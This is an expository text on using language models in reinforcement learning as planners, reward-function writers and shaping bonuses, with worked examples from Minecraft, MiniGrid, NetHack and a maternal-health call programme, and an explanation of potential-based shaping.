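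XENON makes the new guess without asking the language model. It finds the three items already obtained whose names are closest in meaning to the one it needs, and combines their requirements. For the nugget, these could be an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and an iron shovel. The pickaxe and the shovel both need ingots, so the new list includes an ingot along with several things the nugget doesn't need. The only harm is the extra gathering. Once the agent has crafted a nugget, XENON records what was used and drops the rest from the list.

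When Lee and colleagues instead showed the language model its failed attempt and the correct requirements for those three items, it repeated its original guess of ore and a crafting table. It also chose to mine the nugget again, even though that action had just failed.

If several revisions don't help, XENON treats the item as possibly nonexistent. It revises the requirements of everything that depended on the item, and tries to obtain the item only after gathering eight of every material that has gone into making something else.

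The counting rule depends on the controller being fairly reliable. If the requirements and the action are right but the controller succeeds only with probability p, it will fail twice in a row with probability (1 − p)². With p = 0.9, XENON would discard correct requirements 1% of the time, but with p = 0.3 it would do so 49% of the time. Waiting for more failures would reduce these mistakes, but XENON would make more attempts with actions that can't work.

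### Changing the rules of Minecraft

In ordinary Minecraft, a planner can do well by recalling facts about the game from its training text. To separate memory from learning, Lee and colleagues changed the rules in a text version of the game with a perfect controller. They replaced some required items with randomly chosen ones and changed the correct action for some items from crafting to mining or smelting. Under the strongest changes, the agent's initial knowledge was enough to obtain 9 of the 67 target items, down from 16.

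After 3,000 steps, the researchers measured the share of the 67 items whose requirements the agent had learned exactly. They also replaced XENON's corrections one at a time, either asking the language model to correct itself or making no correction.

| Method of correction | Ordinary rules | Requirements changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON corrects both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
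| Language model corrects actions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| No correction of actions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Language model corrects requirements | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| No correction of requirements | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

A test under ordinary rules alone would have overstated how well the language model corrects its own actions. Under those rules, its corrections gave an accuracy of 0.93, against 0.97 for counting failures. When the correct actions changed, its accuracy fell to 0.12, no better than with no correction. The language model did somewhat better with requirements. When both kinds of rule changed, its corrections raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.29, still far below 0.97.

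These figures come from a model with 7 billion parameters. Much larger current models may revise their plans more readily, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. XENON depended little on the planner's quality. Its accuracy stayed nearly perfect with a 4-billion-parameter model, and when it started with one human-written example plan instead of the usual three.

Lee and colleagues also compared XENON with four complete agents. All four lost accuracy as the researchers changed more rules. One relied on the language model's self-correction throughout. DECKARD, an earlier design, also starts from a language model's guesses but does not revise them after repeated failures. ADAM assumes that every item needs all the materials used so far, and RAND keeps its initial guesses and remembers no actions. Lee and colleagues had to adapt DECKARD and ADAM to their set-up, so the results don't show how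 well the original versions would perform. The agents also differed in how they chose what to try next, so the table above is better evidence about the corrections themselves.

In another test, the agents received a complete and correct graph for ordinary Minecraft but had to play under changed rules, so the advice was wrong from the start. XENON obtained a much larger share of the target items than the other agents. The other agents' errors led to further failures, because an agent that can't make a stone pickaxe also can't obtain anything that requires one.

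When the rules changed halfway through training, XENON relearned all seven affected items in every version of the test. The agent that relied on self-correction relearned 80% of the items and ADAM 83% when only the requirements changed, but neither relearned any when the actions changed. The agents knew which items had new rules, though not what the rules were. Without that information, XENON would probably react slowly, because an action that has worked 20 times has to fail 22 times before the counting rule excludes it. An agent in a changing environment would need to give old successes less weight.

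The language model still made the search faster. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues supplied the correct requirements and increased the number of possible actions from 3 to 45. The language model on its own never reached the goal, even with self-correction. Random choice combined with the failure counts worked well when there were few actions, but became slow and unreliable as the number grew. When the program used the counts to remove the language model's repeatedly failed guesses, the combination always reached the goal, in about 50 steps.

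Learning the requirements also takes longer when there are more actions, because XENON revises them only after every action has failed. It needed about 1,400 steps with 3 actions and about 10,000 with 45. Lee and colleagues suggest revising the requirements after a fixed number of failures, regardless of which actions the agent has tried.

### Where XENON failed

XENON did much worse with a weak controller. In MineRL, a version of Minecraft that the agent sees as images, a neural network called STEVE-1 controlled the character. XENON learned the requirements of about 60% of the items, compared with about 90% in Mineflayer, a similar environment where hand-written code controlled the character.

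Items made with redstone, a mineral, caused the most trouble. In MineRL, XENON did not learn the requirements for any of the six redstone items and never made one. When Lee and colleagues gave it the correct graph of requirements, it succeeded 75% of the time.

The language model's initial guesses for these items were entirely wrong. The agent could not learn about redstone by borrowing requirements from similar items, because it had never made anything that used redstone. The remaining option was to gather eight of every material, but STEVE-1 never collected more than seven pieces of gold in an episode. XENON learned five of the six items with the better controller in Mineflayer, which could gather enough, and all six with the perfect controller.

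Like the bias in the drawer estimates, false beliefs of this kind don't average out over repeated attempts. In MineRL, XENON failed to make a ladder in all 31 attempts when it used the graph it had learned, but succeeded in 95% of attempts when it used the correct one. A designer who sees one task fail every time while similar tasks usually succeed should therefore suspect a false belief before suspecting the controller.

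Correct beliefs weren't enough either. In the standard version of MineRL, a planner whose plans were always correct obtained iron items only 27% of the time and never obtained gold or diamond items. For their main planning results, Lee and colleagues used a version that made ores easier to find.

XENON also leaves the controller as it is. It corrects the plans, but it does not use reinforcement learning to improve the agent's skills.

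### Letting the agent outgrow the advice

An agent can also learn to do without the planner. Schoepp and colleagues describe LLM4Teach, a method in which a language model suggests actions and the agent at first learns to follow them closely. As training continues, the agent relies less on the suggestions and more on what it has learned from its own rewards.

One common way to arrange this is to train the policy to minimise

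reinforcement learning loss + λ × (difference between the policy and the advice)

and to reduce λ towards zero. While λ is large, the agent copies the advice, including its biases. When λ reaches zero, the advice no longer affects the loss, and the agent can abandon a bad habit if another action earns more reward.

This works only if the agent tries the other action. An agent that spent its early training following a poor plan may have little experience of anything else. Reducing λ on a fixed schedule weakens good advice as much as bad. The planner learns nothing, so it would give the next agent the same bad advice.

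AdaRefiner, another method in the survey, tries to improve the planner by adding a second language model, which scores how well the agent's behaviour matches the guidance it received. The planner is then trained on this score and the agent's feedback. This should help when the agent can't carry out the planner's steps, since the planner can learn to suggest easier ones. It is less clear that this would correct a false belief, because an agent could follow wrong advice perfectly and still score highly. The error would have to show up in the feedback from the task.

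A third approach keeps the language model's plan but lets reinforcement learning adjust the details. Ma, in *Language-Guided Semantic Affordance Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of putting a box in a cupboard. Before training, a language model divides the task into picking up the box and placing it, and lists different ways to do each. The robot can grasp the box from the top or the side, and place it upright or flat. A simple controller moves the gripper in a straight line towards the chosen position, and the trained policy adds a correction to each movement:

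action = controller's action + learned correction.

The agent also learns which of the suggested ways works. It chooses a way g with probability proportional to

exp(β × V(s, g)) × c(g).

V(s, g) is the return the agent expects from state s if it aims for g, and β sets how strongly that expectation affects the choice. The factor c(g) shrinks each time the agent chooses g, down to a fixed minimum, so options it has rarely tried get extra weight.

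Suppose β is 5 and the expected returns are 0.6 for the side grasp and 0.1 for the top grasp. If c is 1 for both, the agent chooses the side grasp about 92% of the time. If repeated use has lowered c for the side grasp to 0.1 while c for the top grasp is still 1, the agent chooses the side grasp only about 55% of the time and gathers more evidence about the top grasp. Once both factors reach the minimum, the expected returns determine the choice again.

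In simulation, the agent found that grasping the box from the top could make the placing position unreachable, and that laying the box flat broke a rule against tilting it. The language model had not been given that rule when it made the plan, and the agent learned it from the reward.

Ma then ran 15 trials on a real robot, and the trained policy succeeded in 14. When the robot followed the language model's plan without correction, it hit the cupboard every time. However, this comparison comes from one task, and the uncorrected robot could only move in straight lines. The plan itself may have been largely sound, and much of the improvement may have come from learning to steer around the cupboard.

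Ma's agent is also limited to the ways of grasping and placing that the language model lists, much like the Werewolf policy that chose among suggested actions. The learned corrections can adjust a grasp but are unlikely to produce a very different one. During training, the agent also gets a small reward for approaching the position the language model proposed, even if that position is a bad choice. Ma makes the reward for finishing the task much larger, but this does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, as potential-based shaping would.

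### Training with wrong advice

An agent can also practise with errors like those it will meet. In *Words as Beacons*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024) trained agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms, keys and locked doors. At the start of each level, the agent gets a list of sub-goals, such as reaching a key and then a door. It earns an extra reward for each sub-goal it reaches, and a larger one if it gets there quickly.

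Asking a language model for sub-goals in each of thousands of levels would be slow and expensive. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore asked for them in a sample of levels and measured the errors against correct sub-goals. During training, a program instead of the model supplied sub-goals, with errors of about the same frequency and size. A sub-goal might be the wrong object, or a square a few steps from the right one, sometimes inside a wall.

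The agents learned despite these errors, needing 30 to 200 times fewer training steps than earlier methods in the best cases. After training, they can act without the language model. The kind of sub-goal mattered more than which of three language models produced it. Agents learned better from a description of the target object than from its relative position. In one of the hardest settings, they struggled to learn even from perfectly correct positions, because walls blocked the direct route.

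This set-up is probably easier for the agent than a real language model would be, because the program chose the wrong objects and squares at random. When errors are random, the agent can learn over many levels that the sub-goals are usually right. A language model with a false belief might name the same wrong object every time a similar room appears, and the agent would collect the extra reward for reaching it. A stricter test would measure which errors the model repeats and reproduce those during training.

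### How to test a planner

Altering the rules, as in the Minecraft example, can test other planners too. For the cabinet, a designer could start with a simulator in which every drawer opens freely, then add the rule that the middle drawer opens only when the top one is shut.

1. Change a rule that the planner already gets right. If it had no fixed expectation before, learning the new rule doesn't show that it can overcome a wrong one. Change what a step requires, which action works, and then both, since XENON's results show that a planner may cope with one change and fail completely on the other.

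2. Check that the altered task is possible by having the agent follow a correct, hand-written plan. If it often fails, its skills are too weak for the test to reveal much about the planner.

3. Before the agent has any experience of the new rule, ask for a plan 20 times and count how many plans shut the top drawer first. One request isn't enough, because a language model's answers vary.

4. Let the agent make a fixed number of attempts without telling the planner that the rule has changed. Run a second copy under the original rules for comparison.

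5. Ask both copies for 20 plans again, in a new session that keeps only what the system normally stores. The copy that met the new rule should now shut the top drawer first, and the other should plan as before. If both change, the planner is probably reacting to failure in general or varying at random.

6. If the plans stay the same, state the new rule in the prompt and ask once more. A planner that now gets it right can use the rule but did not work it out from the failures, so clearer reports of what happened may help. If it still follows the old rule, more feedback in the prompt is unlikely to help, and ordinary code should remove the failed options before the planner chooses.

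## Having the model write the reward function

To write a reward function, a language model has to turn an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" into code. The code can use only the quantities that the simulator provides, so the model also needs their names and meanings.

The finished code computes the reward after every action without calling the language model again. A mistake in the code therefore biases the reward rather than adding noise, because the agent gets the same wrong reward whenever it does the same thing.

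### Revising the code after training

In *Text2Reward* (2023), Xie, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the task instruction, an outline of the environment written as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. In some runs they added a worked example from a similar task. A program ran the resulting code and returned any error messages to GPT-4 until the code worked. After training, a person watched a video of the policy and described in ordinary language what was wrong. GPT-4 then revised the reward and training started again.

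In one task, a robot had to stack cube A on cube B and let go. With the first reward function, the robot stacked the cube but never released it. The code suggests that this was because letting go risked lowering the reward. Holding the cube in position earned almost 3 per step: up to 1 for having the gripper near the cube, 1 for the grasp, and up to 1 for the cube's position. A finished stack earned 5, but only if the cube lay still with the gripper open. If the cube was still moving when the robot let go, the reward fell to about 1.

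The person wrote that the robot should release the cube, and GPT-4 added a reward for releasing it. Two rounds of such comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started from a worked example. The improvement was smaller without the example.

On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards did about as well as or better than those trained on expert-written rewards. Xie and colleagues also checked 100 functions that GPT-4 wrote without worked examples or error messages, and 13 failed to run correctly. Most of the 13 used a property that belonged to a different object or did not exist. Running the code exposes such mistakes, but a function can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour.

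*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the person with a search. GPT-4 read the environment's source code and wrote 16 candidate reward functions. A program trained a policy on each and scored it with a *fitness function*, a ground-truth measure of success that people had supplied in advance. The program then sent GPT-4 the best candidate and a record of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds and each task had five searches, so finding one reward function could require training 400 policies.

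The generated rewards matched or beat human-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. A simulated hand trained with generated rewards also learned to spin a pen. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, without the record for each part of the reward, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

The fitness function gives Eureka some protection against reward hacking. A policy that exploits a flawed reward has low fitness, so the search drops the reward function that produced it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka needs the fitness function beforehand, so this protection is available only to people who already have one.

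An incomplete fitness function can also favor policies that don't do what people want. When a person described how a simulated humanoid should run, the resulting policy was a little slower than the one chosen for fitness, but most of the 20 people who compared them preferred it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a newer system, RDA. Its designers had found that feedback such as a success rate produces policies that reach the goal while ignoring the instruction, so RDA scores images of each attempt against every sub-task.

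The basic search is still in use. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used a small version of it, run with GPT-6 Astra, as a baseline.

### The faults in generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why some generated rewards don't work. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks and four in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the MiniGrid task DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The environment gives a reward only for reaching the square, and the generated function adds rewards along the way.

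Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in the generated functions. One was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards arrive so often that they outweigh the reward for finishing. The other was misreading the interface. MiniGrid represents actions by numbers, with 0 for turning left, 1 for turning right and 2 for moving forward. If a model treats these numbers as compass directions, its code may reward turning on the spot when it was meant to reward moving right. Other functions relied on information that the environment isn't guaranteed to supply.

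More rarely, the added rewards were too small to affect learning. Wang and colleagues found this fault hard to distinguish from ordinary training failures. Their audit was qualitative, so it is better evidence that these faults exist than of how common they are.

### What an agent earns by walking in circles

One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

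The standard settings of the task show how well circling pays. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page gives the reward for reaching the goal as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps).

According to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), the maximum is 640 steps, and an agent that takes a direct 18-step route earns 0.9747.

Suppose the agent circles a small square by repeating two forward steps and a turn. In 640 steps it moves forward 427 times and earns 427 × 0.02 = 8.54. On the direct route, the agent uses at least two of the 18 steps to pick up the key and open the door, so it earns at most 0.9747 + 16 × 0.02 = 1.29. Circling earns more than six times as much, mainly because reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting rewards.

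Discounting reduces the advantage of circling but doesn't eliminate it. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, circling has a return of about 1.34 and the direct route at most 1.12. Even an agent one step from the goal would get a higher return by turning away to circle (about 1.3) than by stepping onto the goal (about 1.0).

Halving the reward for moving forward to 0.01 would not reliably solve the problem. An agent that needs 300 steps to reach the goal gets only about 0.59 for the final step, including the 0.01. It could still collect a discounted 0.64 by circling for the rest of the episode instead.

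Rewarding each milestone only once, such as picking up the key, is safer. The interface allows this because the function can store what has already happened in the episode. One-time rewards can still change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping would have prevented the agent from gaining reward by circling through the same states, but the generated functions did not have to follow it.

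### Sending the diagnosis back to the model

Wang and colleagues' repair loop first trains a policy on the generated reward for 500 episodes. If the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop keeps the reward. Otherwise it applies simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns of reward hacking. The circling agent would have triggered this warning. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak.

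The language model then receives its own code, the two averages, any warnings and a fixed list of common faults, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, the program trains a fresh policy for 3,000 episodes.

In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first reward function gave the agent 0.01 for every step on which it held the key, which could add up to about 6 over a full episode. The policy succeeded 29% of the time in the short test. The model then replaced this reward with one for progress across the grid, and success rose to 67%. Another revision raised it to 78%. The last version also dropped the repeated progress rewards, and the final policy succeeded 99% of the time.

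The table gives average success rates over 10 runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Task | No added reward | First generated reward | After repair | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% ± 1.1 | 58.3% ± 47.3 | 97.6% ± 3.0 | 100% ± 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% ± 5.3 | 31.2% ± 37.1 | 86.7% ± 28.5 | 29.2% ± 17.8 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% ± 0.3 | 15.8% ± 7.8 | 24.3% ± 10.3 | 18.9% ± 5.2 |
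| LavaGap | 64.4% ± 23.7 | 38.2% ± 19.3 | 54.4% ± 13.7 | 63.1% ± 15.6 |
| FourRooms | 27.2% ± 4.2 | 19.9% ± 6.5 | 23.3% ± 7.2 | 17.7% ± 2.9 |

Wang and colleagues measure their headline gains from different starting points. The rise from 2.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 starts from no added reward, while the rise from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor starts from the first generated reward. Measured from the first generated reward, the rise on DoorKey-8×8 is from 58.3% to 97.6%. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best on average with no added reward.

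The KeyCorridor result is unstable. A repeat with five runs reached only 55.2%, and the average was 86.8% when Wang and colleagues removed the text descriptions of events from the interface. In a test with three runs per version, switching off the reward-hacking warning raised success from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false alarms had led the model to make good rewards worse.

Repair also used up to 4,500 training episodes instead of 3,000. The extra training did not explain the gain on DoorKey-8×8, where the first generated reward still led to only 57.9% success after 4,500 episodes. On KeyCorridor, longer training raised success from 31.2% to 54.8%, so it may explain a good part of the improvement.

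### How much a better prompt fixes

Much of the benefit of repair came from telling the model which faults to avoid. When the model received only the averages and a request for a better function, the success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Including the fixed list of faults raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. The full method, with warnings specific to the function, did better, but chance could explain the difference.

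Wang and colleagues then included the list of common faults in the initial prompt, along with a complete description of the actions, observations and available information. Haiku's first attempt reached 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, about 21 percentage points higher on each task than with the original prompt. The gain is a rough figure because results varied widely between runs. The description alone might produce a smaller gain, since the new prompt also warned about common faults.

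The new prompt did remove the interface mistakes that an automatic check could detect. None of the functions used undocumented information or an invalid action number, and repair had less to fix.

| Model | Task | Better prompt only | Better prompt and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
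| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing a good prompt takes much less effort than repair and should be tried first.

Choosing among several functions may work as well as repairing one. In another experiment, Haiku wrote two functions with the better prompt, and the program tested both and kept the more successful one. Haiku then wrote two revisions without any diagnosis, and the program chose the best function overall. With the same number of training episodes as repair, this averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both are higher than Haiku's results with repair, though again the differences could be due to chance.

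Selection helps because the reward functions differ widely in quality. When Wang and colleagues trained five functions with five random seeds each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation on DoorKey-8×8. But like Eureka, this method needs a true measure of success.

*MLREF* (2026) takes a different approach to repair, revising the parts of a reward separately and restoring an earlier version when a change fails.

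### A diagnosis that was wrong every time

The repair loop did badly on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two MuJoCo tasks in which simulated robots learn to run and hop. Both tasks already give a standard reward at every step, and neither defines success. The program therefore recorded a success rate of zero despite average rewards of around 2,000, and warned of reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

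Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one that checks whether rewards fall or stall during the test. This stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve performance. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,215 after repair and 2,190 with the first generated reward. On Hopper, it was 472 after repair, compared with 882 for an agent trained on the standard reward for all 1,600 episodes. The agent using the repaired reward had only 1,000 episodes of final training, because the loop discards the policies from its short tests.

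Results were mixed on two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target. In Reacher, the first generated reward raised success from 65.0% to 77.0%, and the repaired reward gave 73.7%. In FetchReach, repair raised success from 6.5% to only 12.8%.

### Which people a reward favours

When an agent allocates help among people, its reward function determines whose benefit counts most. ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends weekly recorded messages about maternal and child health. Health workers can phone only some of the recipients to encourage them to listen. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) simulated this programme with 2,100 recipients and 210 calls a week. Gemini Pro wrote reward functions based on income, education and age, and a planning algorithm used them to decide whom to call.

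Even a simple request can have more than one meaning in code. "Prioritise low-income and older recipients" could become either of these:

s × L × O

s × L + s × O

Here s is 1 when the person is listening regularly, L is 1 if she has a low income, and O is 1 if she is older. Otherwise each is 0. The first formula gives no reward for an older woman with a higher income, while the second gives the same reward for her as for a younger woman with a low income.

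Verma and colleagues tested a version of the system from *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) in which the language model both writes the reward functions and chooses among them. When asked to prioritise two groups, the model sometimes chose a function that strongly favoured one of them or harmed the other. A request to prioritise low-income recipients also reduced the benefit to highly educated ones, which the user might not have intended or noticed.

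Their alternative has the language model write the reward functions but not choose among them. A program simulates each of 20 candidate functions, scores it on every goal, and selects one using a rule the user has chosen. The rule can be to pick the function with the highest total score, or the one whose lowest score is highest, so that no goal does too badly.

The next table uses the total-score rule. The gain is the summed percentage improvement for the groups to be prioritised. The unintended shift is how far benefits moved between groups not mentioned in the request, so lower is better.

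| Who makes the final choice | Request to limit side effects | Gain | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Selection rule | No | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Selection rule | Yes | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to limit side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the gain for the priority groups. The selection rule cut the shift by about two thirds, but only when limiting side effects was one of the goals it scored. The program still depended partly on the language model, because each priority was scored with a reward function that Gemini Pro had written for that priority alone.

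The recipients' characteristics and listening histories were real, but Verma and colleagues had to simulate the effects of phone calls, so the gains may differ in size in the actual programme. They also did not show that Gemini Pro consistently prefers a particular group. Its choices varied unpredictably from one request to the next, but once a health programme adopts one of the functions, the same people lose out every week.

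## Adding the model's opinions to an existing reward without changing the best policy

When a task already has a ground-truth reward, a language model can add to it instead of replacing it. The simplest way is to add a bonus:

total reward = task reward + w × bonus

The weight w scales the bonus. An agent can get more reward from the bonus than from the task, as the DoorKey agent did when it walked in circles.

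### A bonus in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried such a bonus in NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The game shows a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, compared 500,000 pairs of screens by their messages and chose the better message or neither. The researchers then trained a small network to give each message a score r that fits these choices:

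P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The score served as the bonus, so the agent could train without further calls to Llama 2.

As precautions, Klissarov and colleagues set the bonus to zero for messages with low scores and divided it by N^β, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. If β is 1, the tenth opening of a door earns a tenth as much as the first. This makes repetition less attractive but doesn't rule it out, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

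An agent trained on the bonus alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The bonus had at least one bias, because Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages.

A harder task gave a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With the two rewards combined, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, yet it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. The agent then left the next monster alone until that monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as finding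 the Oracle.

The task reward alone did not lead the agent to this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that combining two rewards produces bad behaviour even though each produces reasonable behaviour separately. The bonus taught the agent to fight and survive, and those skills let it exploit a flaw in the task reward. When they reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. A designer could hardly have predicted either result from the prompts.

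### Rewarding the change in a score

Circling is an old problem in reward design. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains the general cause. If an agent is rewarded for entering a promising area and is not penalized for leaving, it gains more reward by repeatedly going in and out.

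Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that prevents this. It starts with a *potential*, a function Φ that gives every state s a score. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. To see what it adds to the return, take an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted shaping rewards are

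(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)).

The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do those in Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of N steps, the same cancellation gives

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state where the episode starts. If the other term is zero, shaping changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero as N grows, and so does the other term as long as Φ is bounded.

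Most training episodes end, so the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final state. Grześ shows why with a choice between two goals. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With γ at 0.99, the agent earns 990 for moving to the first goal and 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for moving to the second, so it prefers the worse goal. With both final potentials set to zero, it earns 0 and 100, which match the task rewards. The designer also has to set the final potential to zero when a time limit stops the episode, even if the agent is in an ordinary state that keeps its potential in other episodes.

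Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every task. A different bonus may leave it unchanged in a particular task, but the designer would need to know enough about that task to show this.

### A loop with a wrong potential

Suppose an agent can walk around four squares, from A to B to C to D and back to A. From A it can also step to the goal, which ends the episode with a task reward of 1. A language model gives A, B, C and D scores of 0, 2, 5 and 3, although only A is next to the goal. The discount factor is 0.9.

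| Move | Plain bonus | Shaping reward | Shaping reward after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B to C | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.25 |
| C to D | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3 | −1.863 |
| D to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2.187 |

If the agent receives each square's score as a plain bonus, one lap has a discounted value of 8.93 and circling forever is worth about 26, so the agent will never choose the goal. With shaping, the four rewards in the last column add up to zero, so a lap only delays the goal, reducing its value from 1 to 0.9⁴, about 0.66.

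Waiting on the overrated square doesn't benefit the agent either. The agent has gained 4.05 when it reaches C, but every further step there adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. If it stays forever, it loses a discounted total of 4.05, which cancels the gain.

A time limit can change the best policy. If the episode stops after two moves, the agent keeps the 4.05 in shaping reward, which is more than the goal is worth. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off changes the last shaping reward from 2.5 to −2, and the total becomes 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0.

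The factor γ in the formula also matters because without it, the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the gains come early in the lap while the losses come later, when discounting has made them smaller. One lap is then worth 0.89, and circling forever is worth about 2.6, which is again more than the goal is worth.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is only about the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find. In the loop, moving to B earns 1.8 immediately and stepping to the goal earns 1, so an agent that hasn't yet learned what follows B will prefer B. In a large environment, a wrong potential can keep an agent exploring the wrong region for most of its training.

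Many agents keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes an earlier proof that shaping with a fixed Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to those estimates before training begins. Bad advice therefore acts like a bad initial estimate, which the agent can correct with enough experience.

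Even perfect advice can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of every square in a 25-by-25 grid as the potential. An agent whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When the starting estimates are high, every action turns out worse than the agent expected, so it has to try them all. If they are low, the first action it tries looks good, so it tends to repeat it.

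Slow progress can also earn a negative shaping reward, because when Φ is positive, a small rise in Φ may not make up for the discount. For example, if Φ is the fraction of the required 54 mm that a drawer is open and γ is 0.99, a robot that has the drawer halfway there must move it more than about 0.27 mm in one step to receive a positive shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko correct such mismatches by shifting the potential of all non-final states by a constant, but this can make ending the episode look much too attractive or unattractive.

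Shaping also preserves the flaws of the task reward. With a potential-based bonus, the NetHack agent would still have earned the full reward of 50 for hallucinating the Oracle, though it might have been less likely to discover the trick.

Finally, the guarantee doesn't help when the model's score is the only reward. If the task reward is zero everywhere and the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so no policy is better than another. An agent can learn from such a score only if the designer keeps the final potential or changes the formula, and what it learns is then only as good as the score.

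### Learning a potential from unreliable rankings

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used differences in a language model's scores in this way. They sampled pairs of consecutive states and asked the model which was closer to the goal, sometimes asking several times. A network then learned a score σ for each state from the answers, much as in *Motif*, and the agent's reward was

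σ(s′) − σ(s).

The score differences reflect how consistently the language model answered. For a single pair, if the model prefers the second state in a fraction c of its answers, the difference that fits best is

σ(s′) − σ(s) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

The reward is 0 at c = 0.5, about 0.4 at c = 0.6, and about 2.2 at c = 0.9. So when the language model contradicts itself, the agent receives almost no reward instead of a misleading one.

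To test this, Lin and colleagues introduced random errors into correct rankings until only 60% were right. In a grid world with two locked doors, the agent's average return was about 0 with one ranking per pair and almost optimal with ten. Taking the majority explains most of the improvement. A single ranking is wrong 40% of the time, but if the errors are independent, the majority of ten is right about 63% of the time, tied 20% and wrong only 17%. Ties do no harm because they produce a reward of zero.

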